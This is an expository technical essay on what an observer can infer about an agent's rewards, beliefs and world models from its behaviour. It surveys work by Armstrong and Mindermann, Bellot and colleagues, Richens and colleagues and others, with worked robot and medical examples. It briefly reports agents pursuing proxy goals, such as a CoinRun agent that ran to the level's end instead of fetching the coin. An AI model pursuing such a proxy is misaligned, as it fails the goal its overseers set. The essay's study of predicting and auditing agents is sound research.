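Savage assumes that an agent tries to get what it values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They study how to infer people's preferences, and they assume the observer fully knows the environment and the person's policy $\pi$. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is any function that turns a reward function into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner includes everything other than the reward function that determines how the person acts, such as biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs.

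If the planner is unrestricted, any reward function can explain any policy. For example, several explanations fit the robot that always pushes although its owners want it charged and out of the store. It may want to reach the charger but believe the odds are the reverse of what they are, or it may know the odds and want to be in the store. It may be indifferent to everything and push regardless. It may find pushing rewarding in itself and always take the action with the highest immediate reward, or hate pushing and always take the action with the lowest. An assistant that has to act on one of these guesses cannot guarantee low regret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem from Everitt and colleagues showing that, for any policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible.

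Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the last three explanations of the robot. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. If a planner and reward function explain a policy, running the planner on the reward function generates that policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. But a short program can turn the policy into any of the three, for example by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. These degenerate explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

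Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a reward function from its negative. If a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ explain a policy, then so do $-R$ and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before applying $p$. The second explanation is longer only by the few symbols needed for the two reversals.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the size of every human bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay, and why the shift seems larger for chocolate than for wine. They give qualitative reasons, not a proof, and these may not apply to a trained robot whose errors come from two wrong probabilities. For such a robot, the true explanation might be as short as the degenerate ones, but it could not be much shorter,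 so simplicity still could not single it out. The argument also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation has a very short name.

### Assumptions that narrow the candidates

An investigator can avoid much of this ambiguity by knowing the reward. Reddy and colleagues did this when they fitted game players' beliefs from tasks with known goals. If an agent accepts many known goals, the investigator can directly observe what Armstrong and Mindermann call its planner, which maps each goal to a policy. But dividing the planner into beliefs and a choice rule still requires assuming that the agent is competent. A robot with the reversed odds and a $\beta$ of −5, which tends to choose whatever it thinks is worse, would also push 73% of the time when its goal is the store. The investigator must also be right that the agent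 pursues the reward its trainers specified. One agent trained to fetch a coin in the game CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level instead.

Another approach is to watch the agent in several environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that an investigator who can impose any transition function on a fixed set of states and actions can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible. The number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. If the investigator can use only certain environments, choosing the most informative one at each step is nearly optimal.

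*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing an agent in two environments is typically enough to identify its reward function, if the agent follows the soft version of the Bellman equation. In a single environment, the policy and the value of every state together determine the reward, so an observer who sees only the policy can choose the values freely, and each choice gives a different reward function that fits. If a second environment has the same rewards but different dynamics, the values chosen for the two environments must give the same reward for every state and action. With 100 states and 4 actions, that gives 400 equations for 200 unknown values. If the two environments differ enough in what the actions do, only one reward function remains, up to an added constant.

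An investigator does not always need the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, the inferred reward will transfer to new environments even when the data do not fully identify it.

These results assume that the agent plans well and knows the dynamics of each environment. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing an irrational agent in more tasks may not help, because a planner that takes the same action whatever the reward can do so in every environment.

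Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation could supply. They argue that people must already share some of these, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The softmax rule is one such assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann think it is too strong for people, whose mistakes are systematic rather than random. They think a preference for simplicity is too weak, and hope that some minimal set of assumptions in between will be enough.

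### Competent agents in unfamiliar conditions

So far the ambiguity has come from doubts about what the agent's goals are and how well it reasons. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) remove those doubts by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observer can see the utility, and that the agent's beliefs about its training environment are correct. They then ask what the agent will do when something in the environment changes.

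The environment and the agent's subjective model are both represented as structural causal models. These have observed variables, such as a treatment and its outcome, and hidden variables, which have a probability distribution. Each observed variable is a function of some of the other variables, with no loops. An intervention that sets a variable $Z$ to the value $z$, written $do(z)$, replaces the function that normally determines $Z$ with the constant $z$ and leaves the other functions unchanged. A structural causal model therefore gives predictions for conditions that have never occurred, and two models can match on everything that has happened but differ in those predictions.

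An agent is grounded in an environment if its subjective model gives the correct probabilities for what would follow each of its decisions there:

$$\hat{P}_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d,$$

where $V$ stands for all the observed variables and the hat marks the agent's own model. Grounding thus assumes a match between outcomes and expectations that a log of outcomes cannot establish. Bellot and colleagues think this may be reasonable for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in the environment in question.

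For such an agent, the observer considers every subjective model that fits the training data. The agent is weakly predictable under a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision because the same alternative is better in all of those models. It is strongly predictable if one decision is the best in all of them. With only two options, the definitions coincide, since ruling out one leaves the other.

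The paper's first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability when the change sets $Z$ to $z$. Let $Y$ be the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $c$ be the context in which the agent decides. For each decision $d$, the observer estimates three numbers from the training data. The first, $k_d$, is the probability under $d$ that the context is $c$ and $Z$ already has the value $z$. The second, $m_d$, is the average utility in those cases, and the third, $n_d$, is the probability that $Z$ has some other value. They give two limits:

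$$L_d = \frac{m_d\,k_d}{k_d+n_d}, \qquad U_d = \frac{m_d\,k_d+n_d}{k_d+n_d}.$$

Across all the models that fit, $L_d$ is the lowest utility that the agent could expect from decision $d$ after the change, and $U_d$ is the highest. The agent is weakly predictable if and only if $L_d > U_{d^*}$ for some pair of decisions $d$ and $d^*$. The observer can then rule out $d^*$, because its best case is worse than the worst case for $d$.

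The formulas become simpler if the agent has no context and the utility is either 0 or 1. The lower limit is then $P_d(z, Y{=}1)$, the share of training cases in which $Z$ already had the value $z$ and the decision succeeded. Setting $Z$ to $z$ changes nothing in those cases. In the others, a share of $n_d$, the agent could expect anything from total failure to total success.

### Two models and two opposite treatments

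Bellot and colleagues use a medical agent to illustrate the problem. The agent chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to maximise recoveries. Blood pressure, which has two levels, also affects recovery. Patients fall into five equally common types that nobody can tell apart. During training, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the agent prefers treatment 1. A hospital then wants to use the agent for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at level 1.

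In the table below, each pair of entries gives the outcome of treatment 0 followed by that of treatment 1, with 1 for recovery.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training (both models) | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
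| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Recovery rate | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

The two models make the same predictions for training, so no amount of training data can distinguish them. They also agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. They disagree about the other three types, which the agent has never seen at that level. An agent with the first model would choose treatment 1 for patients on the drug, and an agent with the second would choose treatment 0. Similarly, an agent's values do not distinguish value-equivalent transition functions.

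The theorem bounds this uncertainty. Treatment 1 worked for everyone at level 1, who made up 40% of all patients, so its expected recovery rate with the drug could be from 0.4 to 1. Treatment 0 worked for half of those at level 1, so its rate could be from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent might therefore expect treatment 1 to do worse than treatment 0 by as much as 0.4, or treatment 0 to do worse than treatment 1 by as much as 0.8. Bellot and colleagues report these limits as −0.4 and −0.8. Since neither is above zero, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

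The limits only bound what is possible, so the wider margin in favour of treatment 1 does not make it the more likely choice. A clinical trial of the drug would show how patients respond, but not which model the agent holds, because an agent that had never seen the results could still hold either one.

### Weaker and stronger assumptions

Variations on the example show how the limits depend on the assumptions. An observer can rule out a treatment only if one of the two numbers in its row is positive.

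| Assumption | Lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 | Lower limit on the advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs correct in training, drug fixes blood pressure at level 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| As above, but beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| As above with correct beliefs, but the agent pursues a proxy for recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| No drug, but 90% of new patients are at level 1 for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
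| Something about blood pressure changes, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the agent's model gives every event a probability within 0.1 of the true one. Bellot and colleagues estimated these limits by sampling many distributions close to the true one.

The third row covers an agent that has learned its own goal, correlated with the one the observer can see. The assumption in this row is that at least 90% of real recoveries also count as successes by the agent's standard. With no assumption about how the two goals are related, both limits fall to −1, and the observer can learn nothing from behaviour about what the agent will do after the change.

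The fourth row moves the agent from mostly young patients, 40% of whom were at level 1, to older ones. Both the agent and the observer know the new proportion but not what causes it. The theorem behind this row gives only a sufficient condition, so an agent that fails the test may still be predictable. In the last row, the agent knows only that the mechanism behind some variable has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer then cannot rule out any decision, whatever the training data.

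Agents that are not perfect maximisers are also harder to predict. If an agent notices a difference in expected utility only when it exceeds some amount $\lambda$, the observer can rule out a decision only if another beats it by more than $\lambda$ in every model that fits.

Other assumptions make the agent more predictable. If it is grounded in several environments, in which experimenters have already fixed some of the variables that will change, the limits are at least as tight as those from the unaltered environment alone, because fewer of the agent's beliefs about the new conditions remain undetermined. Knowing the causal structure also helps. Suppose the observer and the agent both knew that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. The patients at level 1 would then be representative of everyone, so the agent would expect recovery rates of 100% and 50% and choose treatment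 1. Bellot and colleagues show that the limits also tighten under a milder assumption, that an observed variable accounts for any common causes.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

An agent's model also implies beliefs about what would have happened to a particular person in other circumstances, and many definitions of fairness and harm depend on such beliefs. By one definition, a decision is fair to someone if it would have had the same expected utility had that person belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues call the difference between these expected utilities the counterfactual fairness gap, and ask what an agent's behaviour reveals about its estimate of the gap.

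Behaviour reveals almost nothing about whether an agent considers its decision fair, if fair means that the same patients would have done equally well had they belonged to another group. Suppose a treatment works for 60% of patients in one group. The agent may believe that it would have worked for any share of those same patients, from none to all, had they belonged to the other group, so the gap could be anywhere from −0.6 to +0.4. Whatever the success rate, the range has a width of 1 and includes zero. An observer can therefore never show from behaviour that the agent considers its decision unfair, or that it considers the decision even approximately fair. Behaviour does constrain the agent's belief if fairness is instead defined by comparing what would happen if someone set the group to each value in turn, holding the other variables fixed.

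Harm is less elusive than the paper's introduction suggests. Bellot and colleagues write there that neither perceived fairness nor perceived harm can be inferred from behaviour alone, but a later theorem places limits on harm. They define the harm of a decision, for an outcome that is either good or bad, as the probability that it turns out badly for someone who would have done well under a default decision. If the default succeeds at a rate of $q_0$ and the decision at a rate of $q$, this definition gives

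$$\max\{0,\; q_0 - q\} \;\le\; \text{harm} \;\le\; \min\{q_0,\; 1-q\}.$$

The formula printed in the paper differs and seems to contain a slip. If a treatment always fails and the default always works, the printed formula gives a harm of 0, but the definition gives 1.

In the medical example, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. From these rates alone, an observer cannot tell whether the agent believes that treatment 1 harms nobody, because it cures everyone treatment 0 would have cured, or that it harms 40% of patients, because treatment 0 would have cured exactly those treatment 1 would not. The observer can rule out any figure above 40%. If the agent gave treatment 0 instead, the observer could also conclude that the agent expects to harm at least 20% of patients, since treatment 1 would have cured that many more.

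### What an observer can still rule out

The medical agent was unpredictable mainly because too few patients had level 1 blood pressure in training. With two outcomes and no context, the theorem lets an observer rule out $d^*$ when

$$P_d(z,\,Y{=}1) + P_{d^*}(z,\,Y{=}0) > 1.$$

Neither term can exceed the share of training cases that were already at $z$. If that share is 40% for both treatments, the sum is at most 0.8, so no pattern of recoveries could have made the agent predictable.

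Suppose instead that 90% of training patients were at level 1, and that among every 90 such patients treatment 1 cured 75 and treatment 0 cured 30. For patients on the drug, the agent must expect treatment 1 to work for between 75% and 85%, and treatment 0 for between 30% and 40%. Under every model that fits the data, treatment 1's cure rate is at least 35 percentage points higher, so the observer can rule out the agent choosing treatment 0 without knowing which model it has. This holds even for an agent that ignores differences smaller than 30 percentage points. If the excluded decision is the dangerous one, this is a useful safety guarantee, and it requires no access to the agent's network.

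The guarantee assumes unlimited data in which the agent sometimes made each available choice, so data from an agent that always makes the same choice in training is not enough. Bellot and colleagues also warn that their limits may be unreliable where feedback is important, because their causal models contain no loops. This seriously restricts their use in reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions usually affect what it faces next.

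## Recovering transition probabilities by giving an agent many goals

A robot can wait, which is worth 0.5, or try to reach the store, which is worth 1 if it succeeds. If the robot always takes the better action, its log shows only whether it puts the chance of reaching the store above or below 0.5. An investigator who can choose the robot's goals can raise or lower that threshold, and the point at which the robot's choice changes reveals the probability it assigns. Richens and colleagues based the algorithm behind their theorem on this idea.

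### Two bets on the same action

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the whole state, can use its history, and never chooses at random.

The simplest goal is a set of acceptable states or actions with a deadline, which can be now, the next step or any time in the future. A sequential goal puts several of these simple goals in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of sub-goals it contains. A composite goal lists alternative sequential goals, and the agent needs to achieve only one of them. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot can either repair a broken machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot will look for the engineer if the repair is likely to fail, so its choice is evidence about how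 hard the repair is.

Competence here means a limited failure rate $\delta$. For every composite goal up to some maximum depth, the agent's policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi').$$

If the best possible policy achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ has to achieve it at least 54% of the time.

Suppose an investigator wants to know how likely a push from the hall is to reach the store. They give the robot a composite goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can push first, then push from the hall ten times and reach the store at most $r$ times. Or it can wait first, then push from the hall ten times and reach the store more than $r$ times. The first move commits the robot to one of these options, so the investigator only needs to observe that move.

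If each of $n$ tries succeeds with probability $p$, the number of successes $X$ follows a binomial distribution, and the best possible chance of winning the "at most $r$" bet is

$$P(X \le r) = \sum_{i=0}^{r} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

The chance of winning the other bet is whatever remains. Raising $r$ makes "at most $r$" easier, and an optimal robot switches to it once its probability passes one half. With ten tries and the true probability of 0.7, the robot faces these odds:

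| $r$ | At most $r$ successes | More than $r$ successes | Robot's opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | wait |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | wait |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | push |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | push |

The investigator sees only the last column, but can infer from the switch at 7 that $p$ is between about 0.65 and 0.74. If $p$ were lower, the robot would have switched sooner, because "at most 6" would already have been the better bet. If $p$ were higher, it would have switched later, because "at most 7" would still have been the worse bet. With 100 tries, the robot would switch at 70, which narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704.

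Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. The investigator doesn't have to test every $r$, because a binary search takes only about seven queries for 100 tries.

An imperfect robot can still give the same answer. Betting on more than 7 successes when $r$ is 7 would cut its chance of success from 62% to 38%, a failure rate of 0.38 relative to the best choice. Any robot with a lower failure rate must switch at exactly 7. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

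### How precise the estimate is

Dividing the switching point by the number of tries gives an estimate $\hat p$, here 7/10. Richens and colleagues prove that its error satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n(1-\delta)}}.$$

The theorem is stated in terms of goal depth. A query with $n$ tries has a depth of $2n+1$, because each try adds two sub-goals (getting back to the hall to push, then getting the right outcome) and the opening move adds one. Ten tries therefore require competence at goals of depth 21, and 100 tries at goals of depth 201. For the robot's push, the bound works out as follows.

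| Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest error with 10 tries | Largest error with 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.145 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.153 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.065 |
| 0.9 | 0.458 | 0.145 |

The bound must hold for every combination of $p$, $n$ and $\delta$, so it is loose for good agents. An optimal robot's choices over 100 tries confine $p$ to a range only 0.01 wide. For agents that are nearly optimal over many tries, Richens and colleagues derive an error that shrinks like $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ plus a term in $1/n$.

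The method recovers certain and impossible outcomes exactly, since an agent with any failure rate below 1 never bets on something impossible. It is much worse at rare outcomes. Suppose one push in a hundred jams the door. With ten tries, "no jams" is the better bet even at $r = 0$, so the robot behaves as it would if jams never happened, and the algorithm estimates their probability as zero. The investigator would need 69 tries before an optimal robot's choices revealed that jams happen at all. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that limited agents need not learn such transitions. This gap matters for safety because the outcomes an overseer most wants to ask about may well be rare.

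### Agents that look only one step ahead

The agent has to be competent at goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that a myopic agent, one that handles only goals settled by its next step, can be optimal at all of them with a policy that contains no information about the transition probabilities. The robot's three-line table (push for the store or the charger, wait for the hall) is one such policy.

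The proof uses the fact that, to behave this way, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to lead to each set of next states. In an environment where all actions have identical effects, every policy is optimal for these goals, whatever those effects are. We therefore can't rule out any value of any transition probability from a myopic policy. The result also holds without exact ties, because tiny differences between the actions can produce any possible ranking while leaving the probabilities almost unchanged.

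With a myopic goal, the robot compares two actions that might bring about the same outcome. The investigator's bets instead make it compare two outcomes of a single action, so even a bet on one try shows whether a push is more likely to reach the store than to miss it.

### A test on simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. For example, the robot might choose between ten pushes that all reach the store and $k$ pushes that all miss it. The probability of ten successes in a row is 0.028, compared with 0.09 for two failures and 0.027 for three, so an optimal robot switches to the run of successes at $k = 3$. The algorithm would then estimate $p$ at 0.72.

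The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with random transition probabilities and at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. Richens and colleagues trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents at each of eleven amounts of experience. They measured an agent's competence by the greatest goal depth at which its average regret stayed within 0.04. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is this depth.

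This happened even though the agents broke the theorem's main assumption. At every amount of training and every depth, the agent failed completely on some goals. Its worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that rate. Being competent on average was enough in practice, at least in this small environment.

The average errors also show what limited the result.

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
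|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error at first, but made almost no difference beyond a depth of about 100. Quadrupling the agents' experience from 2,000 to 8,000 steps still roughly halved the remaining error, from 0.072 to 0.035, as one would expect if the agents were estimating probabilities from samples.

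Each agent was model-based, meaning it learned a transition model from its experience and planned with it, but the algorithm saw only the resulting choices. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model known to be there, but not that it works on a model-free agent, which is the case that makes the theorem interesting. The short runs also make for strange goals at greater depths. A hundred successful pushes in a row have a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-16}$, and an agent that learned only from its own successes and failures would never get any feedback on such a goal.

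### Whose model comes out

The theorem recovers the real environment because it assumes that the agent really does succeed nearly as often as possible. To recover the agent's subjective model $M$ instead, Richens and colleagues require the agent to be nearly optimal according to $M$:

$$P_M(\text{success} \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P_M(\text{success} \mid \pi').$$

The algorithm and the error bound stay the same. The altered assumption requires much less than Savage's theorem does, since the investigator needs only the agent's choice for each goal, not a ranking of every act.

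The robot with the reversed odds would switch at $r = 3$, which implies a probability between 0.26 and 0.35. This range includes the probability the robot believes, but not the hall's actual probability. Letting the robot play out its bet would expose the mistake, because at $r = 3$ it bets on at most 3 successes in ten tries, which actually happens about 1% of the time.

But an investigator who watches the robot make ten pushes to check its competence could estimate the transition probability directly by counting how many reach the store. The original theorem is therefore most useful when there is independent reason to trust the agent's competence. The altered version requires only that the agent act consistently on its model, so its competence doesn't have to be checked against the environment.

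The queries can partly test that consistency. An agent with a single belief about a push should switch only once as $r$ rises, and its implied probabilities for all the places a push could lead should add up to about 1. The queries also expose an agent that systematically chooses the worse option. A single choice could not distinguish such an agent from a sensible one with different beliefs. For example, when $r$ is 10, "at most 10 successes in ten tries" is certain and "more than 10" is impossible, so an agent that chooses "more than 10" isn't pursuing the goal under any beliefs about pushing.

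Neither version shows how the agent produces its choices. Suppose someone gave the robot an eleven-entry table with "wait" for $r$ of 6 or less and "push" for $r$ of 7 or more. We could infer a probability between 0.65 and 0.74 from its policy, just as we could from an optimal planner's, although the robot would never compute or store such a number. The word "contain" in Richens and colleagues' title is therefore easier to defend than "need" in the title of the proceedings version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025).

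Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their theorem allows a model-free method to produce a general agent, but implies that the agent's policy will contain the information in a model. They argue that this removes a main reason for avoiding explicit models, since the agent has to learn the dynamics either way. They also see a safety benefit, because overseers could extract a model from an agent that understands its environment better than they do. According to a related theorem by Richens and Everitt, an agent that copes with changes to the environment itself also needs causal knowledge.

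### Agents that choose at random or cannot see

The theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and that it sees the whole state. Both assumptions are unrealistic for many trained agents, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes them.

For an agent that randomises, he looks for the point at which it becomes more likely to choose "at most $r$" than "more than $r$". This works only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that flips a coin on every query wins half the time on average, which is always at least half as good as the best policy, and its choices carry no information. Below that limit, the error with $n$ tries is at most

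$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For the robot's push, with $\delta = 0.1$ and 100 tries, this comes to 0.074, compared with 0.048 for an agent that doesn't randomise. The investigator also needs to know the probabilities of the two opening moves, which may mean asking each question many times.

Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds under partial observability, even if every state looks identical to the agent. If the robot had no working sensors, it could not tell whether it was in the hall, in the store or at the charger. But the goal has no time limit, so by acting at random for long enough the robot would eventually push from the hall ten times, and no other behaviour would do better. The only decision that matters is the first move, and to make it well, the robot must know how likely a push is to reach the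 store.

He finds this counterintuitive himself, and explains that it happens because the goals refer to the real states, so a robot can achieve a goal without ever knowing it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a robot without sensors could be optimal while knowing nothing about the transitions. Adding a penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result, since moving at random would no longer be optimal. His proof shows that all the information about pushing is in the first choice, and that skill at getting around afterwards contributes nothing to the estimate.

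Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. Written out in full, the original query with ten tries lists all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure, and the list doubles with each extra try. He shows that goals with only two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough. These are much like the goals in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. With them, the error falls in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, again for failure rates below one half. These goals are easier to state but much harder to achieve, because long runs are improbable, whereas one of the two options in the original bets always has at least an even chance.

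### Agents that are competent only in places

An agent may know exactly where a push leads but have no idea what happens when it tries to climb the stairs. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that a single failure rate for all goals is therefore uninformative, since one badly understood transition can invalidate the guarantee even if the agent never needs that transition. They prove that for any deterministic, non-optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the goal, and for any failure rate below 1, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which the policy does worse than that rate allows.

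This impossibility result weakens a striking claim by Richens and colleagues, that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. An imperfect agent of this kind cannot keep to any such rate at every depth. The result doesn't contradict their theorem, which assumes a failure rate only up to a fixed depth. It also covers only policies without memory, which are badly suited to sequential goals. For example, a robot that has to wait in the hall and later push from it must remember whether it has already waited.

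Richens and colleagues had partly met the objection in advance, by pointing out that their proof uses only a small set of goals rather than every goal up to the maximum depth. Lu and colleagues develop this into a method that examines one transition at a time. Their queries ask the agent to choose between exactly $r$ successes and exactly $r+1$. For the robot, exactly 7 successes in ten tries has a probability of 0.27 and exactly 8 has 0.23, so an optimal robot first prefers the smaller number at $r = 7$. The estimate is $(r + 0.5)/(n+1)$, or 0.68, and for failure rates below one half its error is at most

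$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, this gives 0.083 for ten tries and 0.032 for 100, compared with 0.153 and 0.048 under the original bound. But the second term stays the same as the number of tries grows, so the original bound eventually becomes tighter, at around 300 tries for the robot's push.

Their algorithm also takes the true transition probability as an input, and certifies a transition if the range implied by the agent's choices contains that value. An investigator who already understands part of the environment can use the algorithm to audit the agent's knowledge of that part, for example to check that a delivery robot's beliefs about a dangerous door are accurate. It cannot certify the agent's knowledge of dynamics that the investigator doesn't know.

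### How much a single goal reveals

Most trained agents have no input for a goal like "at most 6 successes in ten tries". Richens and colleagues write their goals in a formal language called linear temporal logic, and they suggest trying the algorithm on some existing agents that were trained to follow goals in that language. Letcher and colleagues show that simpler goals are enough if the investigator can read the agent's Q-values. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, describe the class of goals that Richens and colleagues use as unnatural, and ask what an investigator can learn from an agent that maximises a single reward function.

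Their answer is an exact amount of information. In an environment with $N$ states and $m$ actions, a deterministic policy without memory picks one of $m$ actions in each state, so there are $m^N$ such policies. Suppose the investigator begins with no idea how the environment works and treats all transition functions as equally likely. Harwood and colleagues prove that learning which policy is optimal then provides

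$$\log_2 m^N = N \log_2 m \ \text{bits}$$

of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same everywhere, whether the agent maximises discounted reward, reward over a fixed period or average reward.

The proof divides the space of possible environments according to which policy is optimal in each. Suppose two policies differ only in the hall, where one pushes and the other waits. Swapping the effects of pushing and waiting there turns every environment in which the first policy is optimal into one in which the second is. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equally large share of the space, and environments where policies tie have zero volume. Since there are $m^N$ policies, learning which one is optimal narrows the possible environments to $1/m^N$ of the space.

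An environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size used in the experiment, has about 95 trillion policies of this kind, so knowing the optimal one provides about 46 bits. But the transition function contains 1,900 independent probabilities, so this is only about one-fortieth of a bit for each. An investigator therefore learns something about the environment as a whole from a single goal, but very little about any particular transition.

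The result also applies to agents that maximise reward over a single step, provided that the agent might start in any state. This is compatible with Richens and colleagues' theorem that myopic agents reveal nothing, because that theorem concerns which values the policy excludes, whereas Harwood and colleagues measure how far it shifts the investigator's expectations. Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, being in the store or not, and the investigator initially considers every probability of reaching the store equally likely for both pushing and waiting. On learning that pushing is better, they should raise their expected probability for a push from 1/2 to 2/3. They have gained one bit of information but still cannot rule out any value between 0 and 1.

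The exact figure depends on the investigator starting out ignorant. Harwood and colleagues extend it to any starting beliefs that relabelling the actions would not change, but this excludes an investigator who already knows that waiting keeps the robot in the hall. They leave imperfect agents, agents with memory, and partial observability to future work.

### The good regulator theorem

The claim that successful control requires a model dates back to at least 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. People often cite the theorem as proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues argue that it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. The theorem counts this policy as the model, with the action chosen in each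 state representing that state.

By this standard, a robot that waits in the hall forever would be a model of its environment, because it keeps the state perfectly predictable and its policy is deterministic. But an investigator could not use the policy to predict where a push would lead. A policy can qualify even if it takes the same action in every state and so doesn't distinguish between them.

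A constant policy can still be informative if the investigator knows what it is optimal for. In Harwood and colleagues' calculation, it is one of $m^N$ possible policies, and learning that it is optimal for a given reward provides as many bits as learning the same about any other policy. Richens and colleagues also rely on knowing the agent's goals and how well it achieves them, but by using many carefully chosen goals, they can recover the individual probabilities needed to predict what an action will do.

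## Decoding beliefs about hidden states from an agent's memory

An investigator can learn what an agent expects its actions to do by setting it goals and watching its choices. If the investigator can also read the activations of the agent's network, they can look for its beliefs about the present, such as which room it is in. These beliefs matter when the agent sees only part of its environment, because it must infer the rest from memory.

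### What a memory has to carry

Suppose the robot's camera fails again during a push, and this time it hears a fainter hum, four times as likely at the charger as in the store. From the same starting point of 0.7 for the store and 0.3 for the charger, Bayes' rule gives

$$b(\text{charger}) = \frac{0.3 \times 4}{0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 4} \approx 0.63.$$

If the robot stays where it is and hears a second, independent hum, the same calculation raises the probability of the charger to 0.87. The two hums sound identical but should leave the robot with different beliefs. A policy that responded only to the latest sound would treat them alike, so the robot needs a memory.

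It doesn't have to remember every sound, because the belief state already summarises everything in the past that bears on the future. A recurrent neural network, the usual kind of memory for such agents, also keeps a running summary. It holds a list of numbers $h$ and updates them at each step from the last action and the new observation:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, point out that Bayes' rule updates the belief state in the same form as the network's memory update $f$, so a network could solve its task by learning to apply the rule. Ordinary training doesn't require this, because it adjusts $f$ only to improve the agent's rewards or value estimates, and another summary of the agent's history may work just as well.

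### Training a probe and checking it

To find out what the memory contains, the investigator runs the trained agent for many episodes and records $h_t$ at every step. If they know the environment's transition function and how observations depend on the state, they can also compute the correct belief state $b_t$ for the same history. A linear probe is then a matrix $W$ and an offset $c$ that minimise

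$$\sum_t \lVert W h_t + c - b_t \rVert^2.$$

The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the belief state that the probe's predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

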